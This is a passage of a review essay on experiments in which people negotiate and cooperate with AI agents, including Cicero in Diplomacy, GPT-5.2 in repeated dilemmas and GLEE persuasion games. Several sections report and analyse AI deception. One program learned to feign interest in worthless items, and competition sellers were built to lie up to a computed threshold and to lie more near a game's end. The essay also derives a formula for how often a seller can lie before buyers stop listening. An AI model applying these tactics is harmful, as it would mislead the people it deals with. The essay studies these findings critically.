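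People were less honest even with the fair agent than with each other, breaking 57 per cent of their agreements with it and 45 per cent of their agreements with humans. The fair agent largely made up for this by reaching more agreements. People made and kept an agreement in 38 per cent of rounds with the fair agent (0.875 × 0.432) and 41 per cent of rounds with humans (0.755 × 0.548). Overall cooperation was similar for the same reason. How much the extra agreements made up for is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's statistical tests imply that humans reached agreement in about 80 per cent of rounds rather than 75.5.

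A difference in location also weakens the comparison between the fair agent and humans. Among students who knew what they were playing with, the fair-agent group attended sessions in Xi'an, while all the other groups were in Kunming. One of the two Xi'an sessions had an average age of 25 and was 78 per cent women, compared with average ages of 20 to 22 and 46 to 64 per cent women in Kunming. The groups may have differed in how willing they were to cooperate with anyone. The finding that students cooperated less with the cooperative agent than with humans is more reliable, because both of those groups were in Kunming.

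The other half of the experiment helps a little, because its human and fair-agent groups were both in Xi'an and their cooperation differed by only 2 points. But those students weren't told whether their partner was a human or a machine, although on average they guessed correctly. The cooperative agent's disadvantage was also smaller in this half, at 6 points, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wang and colleagues report that their key results were unchanged, but the evidence that people exploit a fully cooperative agent is stronger when they know for certain that it is a machine.

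The paper also compares partners only in games with messages, so it cannot show how much the messages added. The students played a version without messages in the same session, and comparing the two versions would address that question.

### Does breaking a promise now and then help?

Wang and colleagues plotted each person's cooperation rate against how often that person's AI partners had broken promises, and fitted one curve to all three kinds of agent together. Cooperation rose at first as broken promises became more common, then fell. The researchers suggest that an agent willing to withdraw its cooperation, as the fair agent did when it broke agreements, behaves more like a person and so encourages people to treat it as a social partner.

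The curve shows a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how often an agent broke promises or which agreements it broke. They varied the agents' instructions, which also changed many other things. For instance, the fair agent reached more agreements than the cooperative one, and participants found its messages less clear and less courteous. No one who played with the cooperative agent saw a broken promise, so the rising part of the curve largely reflects people cooperating more with the fair agent. It does not show which of the fair agent's characteristics was responsible.

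The payoffs make it harder to believe that the fair agent's broken promises themselves increased cooperation. A person who cooperates gives up 10 points if the partner also cooperates and 30 if the partner defects. If the fair agent defects after 9.6 per cent of agreements, a person who keeps an agreement with it gives up an average of 0.904 × 10 + 0.096 × 30, or about 12 points, compared with 10 for an agent that never breaks its word. Because partners changed every round, cooperating also could not bring a later reward from the same agent.

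If broken promises did help, they must have changed how people saw the agent. Participants rated the cooperative agent as less intelligent than the fair agent, though more trustworthy, likeable and fair. Perceived intelligence predicted how much they cooperated with an AI, but perceived trustworthiness did not. This fits Karpus and colleagues' idea that people feel they owe nothing to a machine that has not had to resist a temptation to defect. An agent that sometimes defects at least shows that it could have defected when it cooperated. However, participants gave these ratings after playing, and an agent's promise-breaking correlated only weakly with its perceived intelligence (0.11).

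A simple comparison within the existing data could test whether occasional betrayal encourages cooperation. People reached almost nine agreements each with fair agents over the ten rounds. If the AI had an independent 9.6 per cent chance of breaking each agreement, about 41 per cent of participants would never have seen a fair agent break one. Their partners had the same instructions and conversational style as those of everyone else in the group. If occasional betrayal does encourage cooperation, these participants should have cooperated less than the others.

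A stronger test would randomly vary how often an agent breaks its agreements while keeping its messages the same. Until someone runs that test, designers have no good reason to make an agent break promises on purpose, because it is just as possible that people responded to the fair agent's insistence on its own interests. An agent could insist on its interests in conversation and still keep its word.

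### One conversation with GPT-5.2

All 234 participants in *Playing Against the Machine* knew whether they were playing with an AI chatbot or another participant. The table shows how often people themselves cooperated:

| Partner and messages | All rounds | First round of each game | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 48.9% | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84.1% | 91.5% | 84.0% |
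| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 84.7% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76.3% | 82.8% | 80.0% |

One chat raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points. The effect appeared in the first round, before the AI had made a move in that game, so it cannot have come only from people responding to its moves. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation about nine times out of ten or more in every version.

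The effect shrank somewhat with experience. In the last three games, one chat raised cooperation by 29 points rather than 35, because people who could not chat had become more cooperative. Participants cooperated more with GPT-5.2 than with a human in the early games, but by the last three the difference was only 3 points and could easily be due to chance. There was therefore no sign in this experiment of a machine penalty once people could talk to the AI.

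The change of laboratory also affects this result, because the participants who played GPT-5.2 without chat were in Birmingham and those who chatted with it were in Lancaster. But differences between the two groups of students probably don't explain much of the 35-point gap, since people in Birmingham cooperated 76 per cent of the time when they chatted with each other.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, chatting before every round added less than one point to the effect of a single chat. It added 11 points in an earlier experiment with human pairs by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), whose design that study largely copied. *Playing Against the Machine* suggests that people had little to repair in later conversations because GPT-5.2 so rarely defected first. Another possible reason is that a random error reversed one choice in ten in the earlier experiment, so players who meant to cooperate could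 appear to defect and had something to explain. Human pairs might also have gained little from extra chats if their choices had always taken effect as intended, as GPT-5.2's did.

The messages also seem to have changed people's strategies. The researchers estimate that 40 per cent of people always defected without chat, compared with between 2 and 6 per cent with either form of chat. When people could chat in every round, the most common estimated strategy was unconditional cooperation with the AI and tit-for-tat with humans. That difference is less certain because few rounds followed a defection.

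### Who kept their word

When cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games without chat, and the human defected first in 99.6 per cent of those cases. With one chat before the game, it broke down in 27 per cent of games, and the human defected first in 82 per cent of those cases. With chat before every round, the figures were 32 and 95 per cent.

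GPT-5.2 talked about the rules of cooperation far more than people did. It stated an identifiable strategy, usually tit-for-tat, in 98 per cent of conversations before a game, compared with 21 per cent for people. When both could chat before every round, GPT-5.2 made a promise or commitment in 99 per cent of its turns and a threat to punish in 64 per cent. People made commitments in 27 per cent of theirs and threats in fewer than 2 per cent. People chatting with each other never threatened punishment, and their typical message was two words long.

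The paper's overall figures for promises and threats therefore mostly describe GPT-5.2. When players could chat before every round, GPT-5.2 followed the strategy it had just stated in 605 of the 655 cases that the researchers could check (92 per cent). People did so in 22 of 26 cases (85 per cent), which is far too small a sample to show whether they are more or less reliable than the AI.

Human pairs provide better evidence about human promises. People who committed to cooperating, usually just for the next round, cooperated 85 per cent of the time. Those who made no commitment cooperated 78 per cent of the time, so most of this cooperation might have happened without the promise. For simple commitments in human-AI pairs, the paper's counts again combine those made by the human with those made by the AI.

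The 50 per cent figure for threats carried out may also make GPT-5.2 seem less reliable than it was. It measures how often the speaker defected in the next move after sending a message that contained a threat and came just after the partner had defected. If the AI offered to start again, warned that it would retaliate against another defection, and then cooperated, it would apparently count as having failed to carry out its threat, even though it did what it said. Some of the supposed bluffs may therefore have been offers of a second chance.

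Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and often kept punishing until the game ended. People were more forgiving. With chat before every round, the average punishment fell to 0.85 rounds, which suggests that chat helped players recover from defections as well as avoid them.

### Can retaliation explain the difference?

When GPT-4 played the cooperative agent, it never broke an agreement, but people broke 68 per cent of their agreements with it. GPT-5.2 was also highly cooperative, and people who chatted with it cooperated about 85 per cent of the time. A likely explanation for the difference is that only GPT-5.2 could retaliate against the person who had exploited it.

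These results are consistent with the incentives, because a selfish person would exploit the cooperative GPT-4 agent but not GPT-5.2. A student who broke an agreement with the GPT-4 agent gained 10 points and never met that partner again. GPT-5.2 mostly played in the style of tit-for-tat. Someone who defected once against a tit-for-tat player and then returned to cooperating would earn 37 points in the first round, 0 in the next when the other player retaliated, and 30 in each round after that. With a continuation probability of 0.80, the expected total is 37 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 150 = 133 points, compared with 150 for cooperating throughout.

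Games between humans show a similar contrast, which supports this explanation. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people had a new partner every round and broke 45 per cent of their agreements with other humans. Human pairs in *Playing Against the Machine* played together repeatedly and failed to follow 15 per cent of their commitments. The measures are not identical, but differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 cannot explain this gap, because these games involved no AI players.

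But retaliation alone was not enough. People who played GPT-5.2 without chat faced the same payoffs and an AI that punished at least as severely, and they still defected half the time. They seem to have learned slowly. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three. A likely reason chat had such a large effect is that GPT-5.2 told people at the outset that it would cooperate if they did and stop if they didn't, which people without chat had to discover by losing points.

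Retaliation also cannot explain why the fair agent did better than the cooperative one, because neither could punish a person in a later round. Their being unable to retaliate may explain why people broke so many agreements with both, but the gap between the agents must come from something else, such as their messages, people's impressions of them, or the different groups of students.

Messages can also increase cooperation when players have no chance to retaliate. *Playing Against the Machine* cites a 2025 study by Niszczota and colleagues, who found this effect with language models in one-shot games. Kasberger and colleagues found that people also cooperated a little with each other in repeated games that were too likely to end for the threat of punishment to sustain cooperation. Simple learning algorithms never cooperated under the same conditions.

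The two experiments with language models also differ in their payoffs, instructions and participants, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of repetition. A direct test would keep GPT-5.2, the chat and the payoffs the same and change only the probability of another round. At a probability of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.35, defecting against a grim-trigger player earns about 41 points on average and cooperating earns 37.5. A sharp fall in cooperation after a chat would mean that people had mainly been avoiding retaliation, while a rate still near 84 per cent would mean that they were keeping a promise to a machine even when breaking it would earn more points.

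## What must an AI do to negotiate in words and be believed?

An AI that negotiates in words has to work out what the other side wants, plan its offers, and write messages that people understand and believe. By 2022, a program called Cicero could do most of this well enough to beat experienced players at a board game about negotiation. Getting people to believe it has proved harder. In a later set of games, Cicero appeared to break fewer commitments than its human opponents, but they suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected one another.

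### The skills involved

Suppose an AI sells kitchens for a furniture shop, and a customer wants to settle a price and an installation date. To reach a good deal, the AI has to do six things:

- Infer the other side's priorities. The customer has mentioned three times that her family arrives on 20 December and has asked about the price only once, so the date probably matters more to her.
- Plan offers. The shop has a crew free in early December, so the AI can offer an early date at little cost and hold out for a better price in return.
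- Say what fits the plan. If the AI intends to stay at $9,000, it should not hint that a discount is possible.
- Track what the two sides have agreed. If the customer accepted 10 December on Monday, an offer on Wednesday that mentions January will make her wonder what else has changed.
- Handle emotion. If she is angry about an earlier delay, repeating the price may end the conversation even though both sides would gain from a deal.
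- Stay credible. If the AI invents a rival customer for the December slot and she finds out, she will also doubt its true statements.

Weakness in one skill can undo the others. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes a competition program that estimated how much its opponent would lose by waiting. It first assumed that the opponent kept about 82 per cent of a deal's value after each round of delay. A single demand from the opponent raised the estimate to 92 per cent, so the program treated the opponent as very patient and made a large concession instead of a fair opening offer. Its planning was sound, but it gave too much weight to one offer. Arnold then made the program change its estimate more cautiously at the start, which cut its average error by more than half in tests with three consistent offers.

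### From menus to free text

Early systems avoided much of the language problem. Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch of the University of Southern California introduced one such system, a web platform called IAGO, in 2016. A person and an agent use it to divide a set of items by exchanging offers, picking messages from a menu, stating which items they prefer, and sending emotional signals such as a smiling or angry face. The agent never has to interpret free text, so researchers can change its tactics or emotional displays and leave everything else the same. But the menu also limits what people can say, so a customer who wants to explain why 20 December matters may find no message for it.

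Gratch and Mell had also worked with David DeVault on a negotiating agent that spoke and had an animated body. Lewis and colleagues based their game of books, hats and balls on that work, but let players type whatever they liked.

Researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to predict each next word from the conversation and one player's private values. The network learned language and tactics together, without anyone labelling which messages were offers or refusals. It wrote fluent English, largely by repeating its training data, where 76 per cent of the messages that copies of the network sent each other in negotiations appeared word for word.

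The imitating program also gave in too easily. There are few ways to accept an offer but many ways to word a counter-offer, so an acceptance was often the most probable single reply even when a counter-offer would have earned more. Lewis and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to have the program practice by negotiating for points against a copy of itself. They kept the copy fixed because two programs learning together drifted away from human language.

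The other remedy was planning. Before each message, the program drafted ten replies, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the reply with the highest average score. Suppose a person offers a deal worth 6 points to the program. If a counter-offer leads to 9 points in four of the five simulations and to no deal in the fifth, it averages 7.2 points and the program sends it. But this works only if the simulated partner behaves like a real person. If real people would walk away half the time, the counter-offer is worth 4.5 points on average and the program should have accepted the original deal.

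Planning seems to have helped against people, while practice did not:

| Version of the program | Its points over all negotiations | Human partner's points | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| With practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

The version with both remedies, the point-maximising program described earlier, did far better against the imitating program, reaching agreement 94 per cent of the time and averaging 8.3 points. It had learned to keep repeating the same demand in slightly different words. This worked on the simulated partner but not on real people, and the simulations had not prepared the program for people walking away.

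The same mismatch made the program less credible. It sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. To people, this looked like agreeing and immediately backing out, and they found it frustrating. In the training data, such openings usually came just before the negotiation ended, so the simulations probably predicted that the words would help an offer succeed.

### Feigning interest in worthless items

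Lewis and colleagues also found many cases where the program asked for items it had no use for and later gave them up as a concession. In their example, there are four books, two hats and a ball. The hats are worth 5 points each to the program, and everything else is worth nothing to it. The program first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats, giving up the books as a concession. The person accepted, and the program scored 10 points to the person's 6.

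Nobody had told the program to do this. The people in the training data were generally honest, so imitation alone would have made such messages unlikely. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the program learned to deceive through trying to earn points. But their evidence is a set of examples, and they do not report how often the program deceived or whether doing so raised its score.

The example also shows how hard it is to say what harm the deception did. The person got every item that was worth more to them than to the program, so no other deal would have given the two a higher total. The program could have proposed the same deal by honestly asking for both hats. But if the person had known that the program had no use for the books, they might have asked for a hat as well and ended with 8 points to the program's 5. The person was not candid either, and turned down the first offer by saying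 the ball would give them nothing, when it was worth 2 points.

### How Cicero chose its words

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for territory. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all reveal their orders at once. Nobody can win without help early on, but players don't have to keep their promises. Each player has to talk to six others over many turns, and may be attacked by someone who was an ally the year before. These conditions make Diplomacy a much harder test than dividing hats.

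Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta published Cicero in 2022. Unlike the program that Lewis and colleagues trained from end to end, Cicero separated planning from writing:

1. From the board and the conversations so far, it predicted the orders each player was likely to give.
2. A planning program used these predictions to choose Cicero's own orders and the orders it hoped a partner would give. Together, these formed its intent.
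3. A language model wrote candidate messages that matched the intent.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the board or the intent, or would have damaged Cicero's position.

For example, if Cicero was playing England and planned to help a German fleet into Sweden, it would write to Germany offering that help. Its messages therefore described its plan at the time it wrote them. The earlier program S# similarly used one component to choose both its messages and its moves. Cicero could still mislead people by changing its plan later in the turn without telling them.

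Cicero played Diplomacy in an online league against people who did not know in advance that one of the players was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. A player can also win at Diplomacy by moving its armies well, so the scores alone could not show that an AI had mastered negotiation, though many press reports treated them as proof.

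### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two explanations. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. They left the messages unchanged in a third of the games, let through only the parts about game moves in another third, and replaced the messages with random ones from old games in the rest.

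The messages made almost no difference. The best of these conditions added 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) compared with random messages, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero therefore doesn't seem to need conversation to beat copies of itself. But the experiment can't show that conversation was useless against people, who might attack a neighbour who writes nonsense. Testing that would have required a silent Cicero to play against people.

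They did run 24 games between people and the normal version of Cicero. They recruited 69 players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them that a program would be playing. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero also ended with more territory on average than people did with each of the seven powers.

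### What the players believed

During these games, people marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also entered their planned orders before each round of talks, so the researchers could see whether a conversation had changed those plans. A program compared what players said they would do with the orders they gave.

| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
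|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 5,151 | 2,276 |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Messages the sender marked as a lie | – | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |
| Suggested moves that changed the recipient's plan | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. This comparison is shaky because it relies on a program that flagged broken commitments, and only about half of the flagged cases in a sample the researchers checked were real. The program flagged just 53 messages from Cicero to people and 35 between people. If it misread people's more roundabout messages more often, some of the gap would be measurement error. The program also could not catch betrayals that didn't involve a promise to make a specific move. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed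 to an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and deceived it without having named a move that the program could check.

People nevertheless suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions rarely matched the lies that senders admitted. Among messages between people, recipients suspected 162 and senders admitted lying in 45, but only five messages were in both groups. A player therefore can't count on being believed just because it is honest. Something other than dishonesty must have drawn suspicion to Cicero, such as the way it wrote or the players' belief that they were talking to a machine.

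Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players became good at spotting Cicero, but the score they give is weak evidence of this. Players reached an average F-score of 0.81 by the end of the game. An F-score combines the share of bots that players found with the share of their accusations that were right, and 1 is perfect. Most opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score measures how well players picked out Cicero, someone who called every opponent a bot would have scored between about 0.77 and 0.81.

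People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, in 5.3 per cent of messages against 2.0 per cent. The table divides each count of lies by the messages sent to that kind of recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divided both counts by all the messages people sent, which gave 3.7 and 0.6 per cent. Their method overstates the relative difference because people wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to other people. The researchers suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. Players could also have lied more because they felt less guilt about exploiting a machine, which Karpus and colleagues found in games without conversation.

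The clearest evidence against Cicero as a negotiator is in the last row. People and Cicero each suggested moves in roughly 8 per cent of their messages. When a suggested move was not already in the recipient's plan, the recipient made it 21 per cent of the time if it came from a person and 11 per cent of the time if it came from Cicero. This measure was more accurate, with about four in five of the detected cases correct. Some recipients may have changed their plans for other reasons, but that applies to suggestions from both people and Cicero.

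Cicero could coordinate with people and mostly did what it said it would, but it won largely through its choice of moves, so its record supports a narrower claim than the headlines made. The games also allowed only ten minutes of talk per turn, which left little time to build an alliance, and the players knew that at least one of the others was a program.

### How often a seller can lie

Diplomacy players rarely learn for certain whether an ally lied or just changed plans, but lies are easy to count in a simpler game. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of three kinds of game in which players exchange messages: dividing a sum of money, haggling over a price, and persuading a buyer. The persuasion game is not a bargaining game, because the price is fixed, but it isolates credibility better than the other two.

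In the persuasion game, a seller offers a buyer one product per round for 20 rounds. Each product is good or bad, and only the seller knows which. The seller sends a message, and the buyer decides whether to buy and then learns the product's quality. The seller earns the same from selling a good product or a bad one, so it always has a motive to recommend the product. If there were only one round, the recommendation would be cheap talk, and a buyer who understood the seller's motive would ignore it.

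A seller whom the buyer expects to be honest most of the time can do better. Suppose that the seller recommends every good product and a fraction *q* of the bad ones, and that the buyer knows this. Let *p* be the share of products that are good, *v* the value of a good one to the buyer and *c* the price, and suppose that a bad one is worth nothing. A recommended product is then good with probability

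*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

Buying is worthwhile as long as this probability times *v* is at least *c*. Solving for *q* gives the largest share of bad products that the seller can recommend before a rational buyer stops listening:

*q* = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (*v* ÷ *c* − 1),

or 1 if the result is greater than 1.

In one of GLEE's instruction screens, a third of the products are good, a good product is worth $120, and the price is $100. The limit is then ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, so the seller can recommend one in ten of the bad products. Out of 30 products, it would recommend all 10 good ones and 2 of the 20 bad ones. The buyer would pay $1,200 for 12 products worth $1,200 in total, which is no better than buying nothing, and would lose money if the seller recommended a third bad product.

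The limit depends heavily on how much the buyer stands to gain. If half the products are good and a good one is worth $300, the formula gives 2, so the limit is 1. The seller can then recommend every product, which makes the recommendations uninformative, but the buyer still gains by buying them all because they are worth $150 on average.

The formula assumes that the buyer knows the seller's rate of lying from the start, but a real buyer has to learn it from experience. It also treats a bad purchase as the only harm from a lie, but people may refuse to deal with someone who has lied to them even when buying would still be profitable.

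### A trial of lying at different rates

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, tested the formula in an August 2026 online competition built on GLEE. They entered four programs that played the seller and always recommended the good products. In each game, they randomly assigned the program to recommend none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the bad ones. They fixed the design, the tests and the stopping time before seeing any results. Of the 7,391 games they assigned, 7,372 had complete records, and the main tests use the 6,425 in which the seller sent either a simple signal or a standard message.

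The results broadly followed the formula. When the limit was 1, so that a rational buyer would buy everything, sellers who recommended every product sold 81 per cent of them, while honest sellers sold 61 per cent. When the limit was below 1, recommending everything reduced sales by about 7 percentage points, so a seller that ignores the limit can lose sales as well as its reputation.

Buyers were less tolerant than the formula predicts, even where buying everything would have paid. If they had followed every recommendation, the dishonest sellers would have sold 100 per cent. The dishonest sellers' actual gain over honest sellers was 52 per cent of what it would have been in that case. A later check suggests that buyers wanted a margin of safety. Lying more seemed to reduce sales where the uncapped formula gave a figure between 1 and 2, and the gains came from games where it gave more than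 2. But Galat and Rizoiu made that check after seeing the main results, and without random assignment.

Buyers also changed their behaviour during a game. When sellers recommended everything, the purchase rate fell from 0.78 in the first round to 0.46 by the sixth, the same rate as for honest sellers. The fall must have been concentrated in games where the products were a worse bargain or where the seller did not know their value to the buyer, because in games where buying everything was profitable, the purchase rate for dishonest sellers averaged 0.81 over all 20 rounds.

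At the same purchase rate, buyers do better with an honest seller than with one who recommends everything. An honest seller's sales come mainly from the good products it recommended. A seller who recommends everything gives buyers no way to tell which products are good, so many of their purchases are bad. Lying helped the seller almost entirely in the first few rounds, before buyers discovered it.

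More persuasive wording did not make up for this. Galat and Rizoiu randomly varied the seller's messages in some games. The seller sold as much with a plain "Yes" or "No" as with a standard sentence, and about 4 points less with rhetorical messages, though that difference could be chance. It is unclear whether wording affected sales by Arnold's program, which chose among moral appeals. Buyers bought after 66 per cent of its messages about loyalty and 31 per cent of those about care, but half of the messages about care honestly advised the buyer not to buy. Among messages that recommended a purchase, the gap was 19 points, and even that may not be an effect of the wording, because the program kept adjusting its choice of appeal to the opponent.

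Shapira and colleagues found that free text can lead buyers to worse decisions. In data mostly from games between language models, buyers bought a smaller share of the good products and refused a smaller share of the bad ones when the seller could write freely instead of sending a yes or a no. With a repeat buyer whose valuation the seller knew, both shares fell by about 13 points. The researchers suggest that a plain signal is easier to check against the seller's record, while extra language adds noise.

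### Recovering trust, and using it

A seller could lose more from a single discovered lie than it gained by lying. Arnold reports that some buyers who caught the program bluffing bought little or nothing for the rest of the game. The same program, playing as a buyer, at first gave dishonest sellers another chance after a while, in case it had only been unlucky. Over 102 games, 4 per cent of the products it bought on these second chances were good, compared with 76 per cent of those it bought from sellers it trusted. Arnold removed the second chances. That was sensible against those sellers, but without second chances, a seller who has lied once has no reason to become honest.

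An agent must act on what it learns about who is dishonest. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. Each project needed four of the five votes. After each negotiation the agents scored how far they trusted one another, and they identified the saboteur within a few games. Scoring alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate, but the rate rose by as much as 23 points when the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores. No people took part, so the result concerns only the agents' skill.

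### Building an agent to deceive

The program that feigned interest in worthless books found the tactic by itself, but the designers of many later agents chose deception because the rules of their competitions rewarded it. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a GLEE seller that, in many games, advises against bad products early on to build trust, lies within a limit based on the formula above, and lies more freely once too few rounds remain for the buyer to punish it. After their trial, Galat and Rizoiu set their main competition entry to recommend every product wherever the trial results favoured doing so, though they warn that this does not show deception to be desirable or safe in real use. The Automated Negotiation League (2026), a contest between programs, gives agents points for how well they mislead their opponent as well as for the deal they reach.

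These agents show that a well-timed lie can help an agent when a game is about to end, but a shop that wants repeat customers has no such last round. The competition scores measure only the agent's own result, so they omit what the buyer loses and whether the buyer would deal with an AI again.

### Were the buyers people?

The fall from 0.78 to 0.46 measures how quickly people lose faith in a dishonest AI only if most of the buyers were people, and nobody has reported how many were. The GLEE Competition (2026) advertised a contest between "agents and humans", and its call for participation invited people to play through a website, but neither gives the number of human players. Galat and Rizoiu describe a shared pool of humans and agents but do not break down their results by type of buyer.

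The limited evidence suggests that programs greatly outnumbered people. In a comparison of bargaining games from the same competition, Srivastava and Aqlan report that about half of their opponents were openly labelled as agents and half had hidden identities. Very few, then, could have been openly labelled as human, though some of the hidden opponents may have been people. The volume of play also suggests that most players were programs. The persuasion trial alone involved about 147,000 decisions on whether to buy in six days, and Srivastava and Aqlan's four agents played about 349,000 games of all kinds during the month.

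Those four agents also show how programs could have produced the pattern in the trial. As buyers, they kept buying in games where it was profitable to buy every product regardless of the message. In many of the other games, they stopped after one confirmed bad purchase. If the pool contained many such buyers, constant recommendation would do well where the formula's limit was 1 and badly elsewhere, much as Galat and Rizoiu found. The fall in purchases may therefore reflect a rule that a few programmers wrote rather than a loss of trust. Playing the same programs repeatedly would also make the results less certain than the number of games implies, and Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their analysis does not account for this.

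Before the competition, Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 people to play the three kinds of game, all against Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model released in 2024. As buyers in the persuasion game, people earned more than any of the 13 language models did in the same role, after adjusting for differences between games. So people were at least not easy to fool. But they all faced the same seller, and the researchers did not control how often it lied. Nobody has yet repeated Galat and Rizoiu's trial with buyers known to be human, only some of whom know that the seller is an AI.

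## How do current language models bargain compared with people?

GPT-5, a model released in 2025, took more of the surplus than trained business students when they bargained over a price, and about an equal share when they negotiated a job offer with several terms. Models from 2024, and smaller ones from 2025, often conceded too much or kept returning to one price. But in most studies of how models bargain, they play only against other models, so the results don't show what would happen if one of the players were a person.

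### Trading coloured chips

Qian and colleagues designed their chip-trading game so that people and programs could play under identical conditions. Each game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private, random value between $0.10 and $1.00. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two simultaneously decide whether to accept. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. Each player makes three proposals and earns the increase in the value of their chips.

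Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Ana and $0.90 to Ben, a green chip is worth $0.50 to each of them, and Ana offers five blue chips for five green ones. She gives up $1.00 and receives $2.50, so she gains $1.50. Ben gives up $2.50 and receives chips worth $4.50 to him, so he gains $2.00. Together they gain $3.50.

Even a profitable trade can be a mistake if it prevents a better one. In one game the researchers describe, a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 each and red chips at $0.10 each traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones. That trade would have earned her $2.00, but she had only one red chip left.

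The researchers recruited 216 people online, who played 144 games in groups of three. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then played from the same starting positions, as did a program written for this game. The program is called a Bayesian agent because it updates probabilities as evidence comes in. It keeps a list of the values the other players might place on chips and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. If a player refuses to give five blue chips for four green ones worth $2.00 in total, the program rules out values below $0.40 per blue chip for that player.

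The researchers scored the groups by their total gain, as a percentage of the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start. In the game with three colours, GPT-4o reached 62 per cent and people reached 59 per cent. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents reached between 74 and 80 per cent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42 to 45 per cent.

### Similar totals from different trades

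People and GPT-4o earned similar totals but proposed different trades. People usually offered about as many chips as they requested and would have gained from most of their proposals. Both language models tended to offer more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and often gained little or even lost from their proposals. Other copies of the model usually accepted these trades, while people refused each other's proposals more often. The Bayesian agents requested more chips than they offered. Their partners often refused, but the accepted trades were valuable.

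A generous trade can add as much to the total as an even one. If Ana offers her five blue chips for only two green ones, she gives up $1.00 and receives $1.00, while Ben gains the whole $3.50. The total is the same as in the even trade because the same blue chips move to Ben, who values them more. The green chips are worth the same to both players, so they affect only how the two divide the gain. You therefore can't tell from a group's total whether its members bargained well for themselves.

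GPT-4o's generosity put it at a disadvantage because it often committed its chips early and then could not take a better offer. Asking the model to draft several proposals and choose among them did not substantially improve its results.

People's even trades, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a sign of fairness, might also come from players who care only about money. A chip of unknown value is worth $0.55 on average, close to the $0.50 value of a green chip, so exchanging one for one is a reasonable first guess at what someone will accept. When asked about their strategies, participants mentioned profit in 112 responses and collaboration in 56.

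### Separate tables

Each group in this experiment contained only people, only copies of one language model, or only Bayesian agents, so people never traded with AI. The figures of 62 and 59 per cent measure how much each kind of group gained from trading among its own members, not how much a person would gain from trading with GPT-4o.

The outcome could differ greatly in a group of people and AI agents. People would probably accept GPT-4o's generous trades, so the group might still reach 60 per cent of the maximum while the AI kept little of it. The Bayesian agents might do worse with people than with each other. They assume that a partner will accept any trade that brings a gain, as the other Bayesian agents did, but people often refuse such trades. Qian and colleagues also suggest that people may bargain harder once they recognise a soft opponent. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) later studied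 people who use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate in a negotiation among several parties.

The two language models date from May 2024, and newer ones have done better in another study that compared separate groups of people and models. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 23 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer covering salary, start date, location and other terms. Each of 13 language models from 2025 then negotiated the same offer 20 times against a copy of itself. Every model also played with a planning aid, which prompted it to track what the other side seemed to want and to set a goal for each round.

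| Negotiators | Share of maximum surplus | Verified deals | Share with planning aid | Verified deals with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 87.4% | 23 of 23 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 19 of 20 | 97.0% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 20 of 20 | 94.8% | 18 of 20 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 19 of 20 | 96.2% | 15 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 19 of 20 | 90.3% | 20 of 20 |
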